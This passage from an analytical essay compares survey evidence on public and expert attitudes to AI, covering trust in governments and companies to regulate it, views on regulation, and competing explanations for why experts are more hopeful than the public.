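Ipsos's age limit explains little of the difference. About one American adult in ten is 75 or older, and even if all of them trusted the government, including them would raise Ipsos's 31% only to about 38%. Having too many Democrats in the sample could not explain the difference either. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, trusted the United States to regulate AI, so even a sample of only Democrats would have given 36%, still above Ipsos's 31%. People who join online panels could still be less trusting for other reasons.

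The answer options are a more likely cause. Someone with lukewarm confidence in the US government can choose "some" trust in Pew's survey, which Pew counts as trust, but might well disagree with Ipsos's flat statement that they trust the government. The wording could also matter, because "the government" may bring particular politicians to mind, and a person can think a government is capable of enforcing rules without thinking it is responsible. Any tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised Ipsos's figure rather than lowered it.

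Results from other countries also suggest that Pew's question gets more favorable answers than Ipsos's. Pew found that about two thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trusted their own country to regulate AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Ipsos's figures for those countries were 49%, 48% and 46%. In India, Pew found 89% and Ipsos 65%.

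Pew's median for trust in one's own country to regulate AI was 55%, and Ipsos's average was 54%. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two surveys cover different sets of countries. The United States was last in Ipsos's survey. It was also below the median in Pew's, but above Greece, where only 22% trusted their country to regulate AI, half the American share.

### A view of AI or a view of government

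People who distrust their government to regulate AI may think it does not understand the technology, or they may distrust it on everything. Neither survey distinguishes between these reasons. Asking the same people how much they trust the same government to regulate something else, such as medicines or banks, would help to tell them apart.

The party difference is the best evidence that Americans were largely judging the government. Two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Republicans were 18 points more trusting than Democrats, although they are usually more skeptical of regulation. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party also had more trust in their country to regulate AI in most of the countries they studied. If support for the governing party drives the answers, a change of president could reverse the American party gap without any change in AI policy.

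Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* describes Americans' general trust in the US government as among the lowest in nearly seven decades of measurement. One would therefore expect low trust in its regulation of AI even if Americans had no view on AI.

In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the difference was 35 points.

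Ipsos's results for the 30 countries give little support to its suggestion that low trust in the government could explain some of Americans' nervousness about AI. The correlation between trust in the government to regulate AI and nervousness is close to zero (0.04). Singaporeans are the most trusting and 58% of them are nervous, while the Japanese are among the least trusting and only 29% are nervous.

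Across countries, trust in government to regulate AI correlates with excitement about AI (about 0.7) and even more closely with trust that companies using AI will protect personal data (about 0.8), perhaps because people in some countries are generally more trusting or more likely to agree with survey statements. Hungary is an exception. Hungarians were among the least likely to trust their government on AI, but 55% trusted companies with their data, seven points above the average, so their distrust seems to be about their government rather than AI.

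Both surveys are therefore better evidence of how people see their government than of how they see AI. Low trust also does not show that people oppose regulation, because Americans who fear too little regulation of AI companies and those who fear too much can both say they do not trust the government.

### The EU, the United States and China

Pew also asked people in the 25 countries about other regulators. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives the medians, which are the results for the middle country when all 25 are put in order:

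| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which could have raised its overall median. Median trust in the EU was 54% among those nine and 48% among the others. The EU's lead therefore comes partly from its own members, but 48% is still well above the medians for the United States and China.

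Trust varied widely between countries. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI. More adults trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7% of Japanese adults trusted it. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country, 43% trusted the EU and 13% trusted China.

The EU might be more trusted because it adopted a broad AI law in 2024, while the United States had no comparable federal law. In 19 countries, people with more education, who are more likely to have heard of the law, trusted the EU more than people with less education did. In Britain, for example, 67% of those who had studied beyond secondary school trusted the EU, compared with 49% of others.

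In the examples Pew Research Center gives, trust in a regulator varied somewhat more with people's opinion of that regulator than with their feelings about AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. In Turkey, the corresponding figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. In Greece, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. These are probably among the larger differences Pew found, so they are only a rough guide to which factor matters more. However, trust in the United States to regulate AI was linked to favorable views of the country in every other country surveyed, and to excitement about AI in only 19.

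People on the left tend to trust the EU to regulate AI more than people on the right do, while the reverse is true of the United States. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left and 61% of those on the right trusted the EU to regulate AI. In Australia, 15% of people on the left and 53% of those on the right trusted the United States. Attitudes to Brussels and to the Trump administration seem a more likely explanation for this pattern than anything either group knows about AI.

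### Too little regulation or too much

Americans who distrust their government on AI do not, for the most part, want it to leave AI alone. In the CHIP50 survey of all 50 states, 41% feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% that it would go too far, and 33% were not sure. Pew had found a larger majority in 2024, when 58% of the public feared too little regulation. (Pew's AI experts had much the same worry.)

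The "not sure" option accounts for part of the difference. Pew also offered it, but only 21% chose it. The last column below includes only respondents who said there would be, or had been, too little or too much regulation.

| Survey | Too little | Too much | Third answer | "Too little" as a share of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 58% | 21% | 21% not sure | 73% |
| CHIP50, published August 2025 | 41% | 27% | 33% not sure | 60% |
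| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 65% | 8% | 26% about the right amount | 89% |

Excluding respondents who were unsure reduces the gap between Pew and CHIP50 from 17 points to 13. Their responses therefore account for about a quarter of the gap, and other differences between the surveys must explain the rest.

By the same calculation, if CHIP50 had not offered a "not sure" option, it would probably have reported that about six in ten Americans feared too little regulation, rather than 41%, even though their opinions would have been the same. This assumes that the unsure would have divided like everyone else. Depending on how they answered, the figure could have been anywhere from 41% to 74%.

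Some people who answered "not sure" may also have had an opinion. Neither Pew nor CHIP50 let people answer that regulation would be about right, so someone who expected that might have chosen "not sure". The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania offered that answer, and 26% chose it. Its question was also about what the government had already done, which is easier to judge than what it will do. Its 65% is therefore not evidence that demand for regulation has grown since the other surveys.

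#### Who is unsure

In CHIP50's results, 46% of college graduates feared too little regulation, compared with 34% of people with no education beyond high school. Stanford HAI describes this as stronger support for regulation among the educated, but about a third of the 12-point gap comes from graduates being more willing to give an opinion. Only 28% of graduates were unsure, compared with 38% of the less educated group. Among people who gave an opinion, 64% of graduates and 56% of the less educated group feared too little regulation.

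Age made a bigger difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 51% feared too little regulation and 16% too much. Adults under 30 were almost evenly split, at 38% and 35%. These figures are from 2025, before the latest rise in young adults' concern about AI, so their views on regulation may have changed since.

Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to fear too little regulation (45% versus 40%). Northeastern Global News points out that the states did not divide along party lines either. Fear of too little regulation was most common in Missouri, which votes Republican, and Washington, which votes Democratic (48% in both). Fear of too much regulation was most common in New York and Tennessee (31% in both).

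According to the Shorenstein Center, in every state more people feared too little regulation than too much. The results for individual states are less certain, because nearly 21,000 respondents average about 420 per state. In a sample of that size, one answer's lead over another has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the lead in New York was only 5. The national pattern is secure because so many states lean the same way.

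#### An exception to party views on regulation

Democrats and Republicans disagree about regulating business in general but largely agree about regulating AI. In a poll published by Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI. Asked about regulating business in general, 65% of Democrats chose one answer and 61% of Republicans chose the opposite. Only 11% were unsure about AI, a third of the share in CHIP50. Advocacy groups have a reason to publish polls that suit their cause, but the contrast is informative because the same people answered both questions.

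The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes another survey, in which 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. The researchers expected a party divide but did not find one.

In Annenberg's survey, majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little, but the share was larger among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (53%). Democrats may find it easier than Republicans to criticize a Republican administration, so this question too may partly measure views of the government. People were also divided over who should take the lead, with 52% preferring the federal government to the states.

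### A choice between innovation and regulation

One result in the AI Index, however, appears to show a preference for innovation over regulation. In the 21-country survey that Ipsos ran for Google, 58% of respondents thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. In the United States the split was 53% to 44%. More people chose protection than innovation only in Ireland, South Africa and India.

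This question is not a fair test of whether people prefer innovation to regulation, although Stanford HAI titles its chart "AI innovation vs. AI regulation". The first option mentions curing diseases, and medicine is one of the most popular uses of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that medical research was the only area in Annenberg's survey where a majority (57%) expected AI to have a positive impact. The second option presents regulation only as a way to protect "industries", which suggests sheltering companies from competition. Neither option fits people who want rules to protect children, privacy or elections, or to prevent catastrophes.

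The two are also compatible, since a government can fund medical AI and restrict other uses. Respondents seem to have had no way to choose both or neither. In almost every country the two answers add up to 100%, as they do for the other either-or questions in the Ipsos results. In one of those questions, respondents chose between saying that their country's economy can benefit from AI and saying that the country is "putting limitations on AI" that will prevent this. People who think the limitations are too weak had no answer that fit their view.

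The choice leaves out concerns that people reported elsewhere in the survey. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of Americans rated their concern about criminals and other "bad actors" using AI at 8 or more, so at least 18% of Americans must have been this concerned and also put innovation first. The order of the countries is also odd, because people in France (65%) and Germany (63%) were more likely to put innovation first than people in India (46%) or Singapore (53%), who are far more enthusiastic about AI. Respondents may have taken the question to be about protecting existing industries, which is roughly how it was worded.

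Google sells AI and would benefit from light regulation, so the wording deserves a close look, though this doesn't prove that the company slanted it. Offering respondents a different choice can produce the opposite headline. Fox News reported that the roughly 1,000 registered voters in its 2026 poll "rank safeguards ahead" of innovation. "Safeguards" sounds as appealing as "advances in medicine", and if a survey pairs either with a less attractive option, most respondents will probably choose it.

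The 58% shows that people value medical and scientific progress from AI more than protecting industries from it. This does not conflict with the finding that many Americans want more regulation.

### Trust in AI companies

In 2025, Ipsos found that 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In the United States, the figures were 31% and 33%, so Americans had little trust in either.

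More recent surveys have asked about the companies that make AI. The polling company Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who do not. In its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies scored −14 for using AI responsibly, better than the federal government, large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and social media (−23). Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

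Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked respondents whom they trust to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", followed by the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", while 34% did not trust them at all.

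The 13% leaves out people who trust the executives "some", so it is not comparable with the other figures. Comparing it with the scientists' 54% overstates the difference. Among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 44% trusted AI executives and 34% trusted Congress. The survey does not show whether the use or the trust came first.

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported on surveys in Europe and the United States and concluded that distrust of AI extends to the technology executives who promote it. People can distrust these executives and still trust the tools for a particular purpose. Just over half of the employees in the Melbourne survey trusted AI for work, but someone who relies on a chatbot to summarize a report may not want its maker to write the law.

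### AI as an issue before the 2026 midterm elections

Widespread demand for regulation and distrust of both government and companies gave politicians a reason to campaign on AI in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Six months before the vote, The Philadelphia Inquirer covered Annenberg's survey and linked public anxiety to jobs and to protests against data centers, which many people feared would raise energy costs. Only 14% of the survey's respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on household utility costs.

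The same polls suggest why AI might not change many votes. An issue affects how people vote if they care about it and see a difference between the candidates. Supporters of both parties leaned towards more AI regulation, so a candidate of either party could promise it without upsetting most of their own voters. If both candidates do, a voter worried about AI has no obvious reason to switch.

Polls that ask whether AI matters to voters can exaggerate its effect. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would call a clear plan on any serious subject unimportant, and respondents to this question did not have to rank AI against prices, healthcare or immigration.

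## Why experts and the public differ: the explanations and their tests

Distrust of governments and companies is one of at least six explanations for why AI experts are more hopeful than the public. Each makes a prediction that surveys can test, at least roughly.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Experts know more | People who learn about AI become more hopeful |
| Experts use AI more | Heavy users are more hopeful, and hope rises as use spreads |
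| Experts gain while others bear the risks | Experts are most favorable to whatever benefits them |
| The field attracts hopeful people | Newcomers to the field are as hopeful as veterans |
| The public judges risk by dread, control and fairness | The groups differ most over catastrophic or uncontrollable dangers |
| The public distrusts the institutions in charge | Experts trust those institutions more |

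Several of these explanations could be true at once. It helps to look first at what experts and the public disagree about, because much of their disagreement is not about AI's dangers.

### A gap about benefits more than harms

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 replies. Some of their questions came from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. In that survey, 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. But both groups most often picked the same three likely harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, though those based in the UK gave much the same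 answers as the rest.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), who grouped people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Scientists who were hopeful about AI therefore typically saw dangers too.

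A German study makes it possible to put numbers on this. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to rate short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios. On a scale from −100 to +100, the averages were:

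| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers also estimated how each group's ratings of risk and benefit combine into its overall judgment. For the public, the result was:

value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

For the experts, it was:

value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

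The public's average score is lower than the experts' because the public sees more risk and less benefit. Risk also counts for more in the public's formula, a difference that Brauner and colleagues emphasize, but this does not explain the lower average. Putting the experts' ratings of risk and benefit into the public's formula gives −3.6 − 7.0 + 10.8, or about 0, which is slightly higher than the experts' own −4. This raises the public's score by about 20 points, of which about 14 come from benefit and 6 from risk. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20, the same as the public's actual score.

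These formulas describe associations, and someone who already dislikes AI may rate its benefits low for that reason. Still, explaining only why people fear AI would miss the larger part of this gap. Work is partly an exception, because the public in Pew's survey was also much more likely than experts to expect AI to harm how people do their jobs and to worry about job losses.

### Elon University's survey on human abilities

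Elon University asked experts and the US public the same question about how AI will have affected 12 human abilities by 2035. It surveyed a random sample of the public but selected the experts much more loosely. According to *Being Human in 2035*, Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 2,000 people from its own database and encouraged them to share the link. The list included engineers and technology executives, but also lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and people active in civil society. Between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, 301 people answered at least part of the survey, with about 250 to 260 answering each question. The center calls the expert survey "nonscientific", and it has no meaningful margin of error.

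| Ability | Mostly negative, experts | Mostly negative, public | Mostly positive, experts | Mostly positive, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 55% | 14% | 9% |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 53% | 21% | 14% |
| Thinking analytically about thinking | 36% | 53% | 27% | 10% |
| Acting independently | 44% | 49% | 29% | 11% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 49% | 12% | 8% |
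| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 48% | 40% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| Confidence in their own abilities | 48% | 43% | 16% | 17% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 42% | 14% | 12% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 42% | 18% | 9% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 41% | 10% | 9% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 38% | 42% | 24% |

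These are Elon's own figures. The chart in the AI Index matches them, but the text beside it does not. Stanford HAI writes that 51% of the public and 34% of experts expect harm to social and emotional intelligence, a gap of 17 points instead of 5. For mental well-being, it gives 55% of the public and 53% of experts, but Elon's figures are lower and show that experts were more negative than the public.

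Averaged over the 12 abilities, experts were 5 points less likely than the public to expect mostly negative change and 10 points more likely to expect mostly positive change, so the groups again differed more over benefits than harms. More experts expected gains than losses in creativity, decision-making and curiosity, while more of the public expected losses than gains in every ability.

These gaps are far smaller than the 50-point gap Pew found on jobs. This may be because Elon's experts were a broader group than people who publish and speak about AI, and so were less invested in it. The difference could also come from the subjects the surveys asked about, since Pew's experts were pessimistic about personal relationships too.

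### Whether knowledge makes people hopeful

If experts are hopeful because they know more, members of the public who know more should be hopeful too. The evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Brauner and colleagues review, one found that computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did, and another linked technical competence to trust. A third found that people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

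*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. They were no more confident that it was capable or ethical. Willingness to use AI is different from expecting it to be good for society, and knowledge may affect the two differently.

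Elon's public survey also fits poorly with the knowledge explanation. People with more formal education were more likely to expect AI to damage human abilities, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) calls striking because educated people usually welcome new technology. But education is only a rough substitute for knowledge of AI, and in the first AI Monitor, more educated respondents were more hopeful. The knowledge explanation is harder to reconcile with the views of young Americans, who have heard more about chatbots than older people have but have become warier.

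What people learn about AI probably affects their views as much as how much they learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a discussion at Harvard about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% came away seeing more risk and none saw less. The self-described experts who changed their views all saw less risk. The newcomers' response is an example of information increasing concern, but the groups were tiny (there were probably about 15 newcomers), and an event about catastrophe is a poor guide to how a course on machine learning would change people's views.

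Experts gave fewer "not sure" answers than the public, which suggests that knowledge makes people more certain of bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the German study, experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to improve health, but also more likely to expect it to favor certain groups of people.

### Whether use makes people hopeful

People who use AI a lot feel better about it, as Gallup found among young Americans. But use alone is a weak explanation for the gap, because generative AI spread quickly between 2024 and 2026 without Americans becoming any more excited about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that Americans are using AI more while their views of it "sour".

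*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners, from universities and companies, with 212 members of the public. Among the public respondents, 83% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Over half of the public respondents used chatbots in their free time, so at least a third must have both used chatbots and thought AI's effect was negative. The study recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey exchange, and most lived in Europe. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of public opinion anywhere, but the overlap does show that regular users can disapprove of AI's effect on society.

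A person can find a chatbot handy for writing emails and still think chatbots are bad for schools or the job market. Pew asked mostly about society, where personal experience is of limited help.

### Who gains, and who enters the field

The best evidence for the interest explanation comes from views on training data. AI companies train their models on text and images that other people made, often without asking. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners thought companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners' careers benefit from faster progress while many other people's jobs are at risk.

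The much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found a smaller difference. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of researchers in industry and 20% of the UK public thought companies should be free to train on any public data. Academics sided with the public and were even more likely to want creators' explicit permission. We would expect this order if self-interest shaped people's views, but the 5-point difference between industry researchers and the public is small.

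Other results fit the self-interest explanation less well. About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from other people's. In a YouGov survey, 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry feared that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. These workers do not necessarily profit from AI, so neither result tests the explanation well. But Pew's experts were 40 percentage points more likely than the public to be hopeful about medical care, where AI researchers are patients like anyone else. Most of them also worried about too little regulation, which one would not expect from people protecting their income.

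Career choice could also connect interest and hope. Someone who thinks AI will do great harm is less likely to start a doctorate in it, and a researcher who comes to think so may leave. Pew's data fit this account fairly well, because its youngest experts were as hopeful as its oldest. If hope came from accumulated knowledge, the oldest should have been more hopeful.

The same pattern would appear if a year or two of study were enough to make people hopeful, so it does not show that selection is the cause. A proper test would ask students about AI before they choose a subject and again several years later, which none of these surveys did. Selection also leaves many critics in the field, since nearly half of the practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed thought AI was currently bad for society. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of these critics may stay to steer the technology in a better direction.

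### Dread, control and fairness

A different explanation, from research on risk perception, is that experts and the public mean different things by "risk". In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards. Experts' ratings mostly followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year. Other people's ratings also depended on how new and poorly understood a hazard was, and on how much they dreaded it. Dread covered how catastrophic, involuntary and uncontrollable the hazard seemed and whether its risks fell unfairly. In Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

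AI is new, few people feel that they control it, and some of its developers warn of catastrophe, so it should score high on both dimensions. Some results fit this prediction. In the German study, the public thought it more likely than experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did.

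Slovic's research also found that people who see a technology as useful tend to see it as safe, as though one overall feeling shaped both judgments. The German study found a similar pattern, with a correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit of −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among experts, who were more likely to consider AI both useful and dangerous.

But dread does not explain why the gap is so wide on jobs, the economy and medicine, none of which is a typical catastrophe. Losing a job to AI could reasonably count as dread in Slovic's sense, since it is involuntary and unfair, but a theory with this many ingredients can explain almost any result. Experts also care about fairness and control. A large majority of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and in Pew's survey experts were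 as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives.

Some worry about AI may have little to do with AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a Pew survey to sort 5,255 US adults into four groups by their attitudes to AI, from moderate skeptics to the 29% in "extreme alarm". The more concerned people were about AI, the more serious they considered local driving hazards such as speeding. The researchers see this as a sign of underlying worldviews, though some people may tend to choose stronger answers in surveys. Nobody has asked AI experts the same questions, so it is unknown whether they worry less about everything.

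### Distrust that experts share

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes to AI depend heavily on who is using it and for what. Knowledge of the technology is only one of many influences. For example, a patient may trust an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital. People also tend to be more supportive when AI assists human judgment than when it replaces it.

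This makes distrust a good explanation for differences within the public but a poor one for the gap between the public and experts. Pew's experts distrusted AI companies almost as much as the public did, and a 4-point difference in distrust cannot by itself explain a 50-point difference in hope about AI's effect on work.

Distrust could still matter if it has different consequences for experts and the public. An AI researcher who distrusts her employer can change jobs, publish criticism or at least anticipate what the company will do, while a call center worker who distrusts the same company can do little about its decisions. This is plausible, but the surveys included no questions about it.

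### The same forecasts but different policies

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults that separates what people expect from what they want. The median researcher thought there was a 25% chance that an AI system with experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain, would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%, and the two groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly.

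Yet the two groups wanted different policies:

| | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate now | 41% | 66% |

Better information about when such systems might arrive would not close these gaps, because the groups already agree about that. Some of the disagreement may still be about facts, since 59% of the public thought these systems would be more dangerous than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers. Researchers also have a professional interest in being allowed to build things. Even so, the result shows that groups can agree on a forecast and still disagree widely about what to do.

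### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

Experts and the public have differed this much before. In 2015, Pew and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published a comparison of 2,002 US adults and 3,748 AAAS members, surveyed in 2014. Among the scientists, 88% considered genetically modified (GM) food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. That 51-point gap was the widest in the study and almost the same size as the gap on AI and jobs. Scientists were also more likely to favor building more nuclear power plants (65%, compared with 45% of the public).

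The American public has hardly changed its mind about whether GM food is safe. In a Pew survey from 2019 and 2020, 27% called it safe, 38% called it unsafe, and a third chose a new option, saying they did not know enough. Among those who answered safe or unsafe, 42% said it was safe, compared with 39% in 2014. The share who thought GM food was worse for health than other food even rose in Pew's surveys, from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

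Pew found that Americans' support for more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 56% in 2024. If scientists' support is still 65%, the gap between them and the public has shrunk from 20 points to 9, but Pew does not appear to have asked scientists again. Americans probably didn't learn much about reactors in those four years. Worries about energy prices, imported fuel and climate change are likelier reasons for the rise, and they have more to do with nuclear power's benefits than its safety. Experts and the public also differ most over benefits in the case of AI.

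Knowledge seems to matter more for GM food than for AI. Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents of GM food knew the least about genetics but believed they knew the most. But scientists can already study whether a food is safe to eat, whereas Pew asked people to predict AI's effect on society over 20 years, and nobody has such evidence about that.

The experts also differ. AAAS members come from every branch of science, and few of them develop GM crops or run reactors, whereas Pew's AI experts mostly work on the technology they were judging. The benefits differ too. GM food mainly helps farmers and seed companies, and shoppers rarely notice any advantage from it, while hundreds of millions of people use AI by choice. If visible benefits were enough to win people over, the public should be accepting AI more readily than it accepted GM food.

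### Better information or a say in the decision

One explanation for the gap is that the public needs better information, and for some questions this is right. More than a third of British adults think AI could not improve people's lives in any way, and many of them have probably not heard about its uses in medicine. Whether AI drives better than people can be checked against crash statistics, and experts were far more likely than the public to say it does. The public also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more than experts did, though it was closer than experts on driverless taxis.

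O'Donovan and colleagues reject the explanation, often given by scientists and officials, that people mistrust new technology out of ignorance. The other explanation is that people are judging who will gain from AI and who will make the decisions. Knowing how to train a model does not help anyone decide whether a novelist should be paid for her books, or whether cheaper insurance is worth 12 clerks' jobs. An AI researcher's opinion on these questions is one among many, and the clerks know better than the researcher what their work means to them.

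This second reading has a limit, because who gains from AI is partly a question of fact. Economists study whether AI will raise or lower office workers' wages. The public can be wrong about this, and so can computer scientists, who are no better trained to answer the question.

The information reading seems stronger for driving and medical care, where people can compare AI's results with those of drivers and doctors. The other reading seems stronger for work and the economy, where the gap is widest and the experts' technical knowledge is least relevant. To test this, researchers could tell one random group what AI can do and another how employers plan to share the gains, then ask both groups Pew's question about jobs. If the second group's answers changed more, the dispute would be mainly about who benefits.
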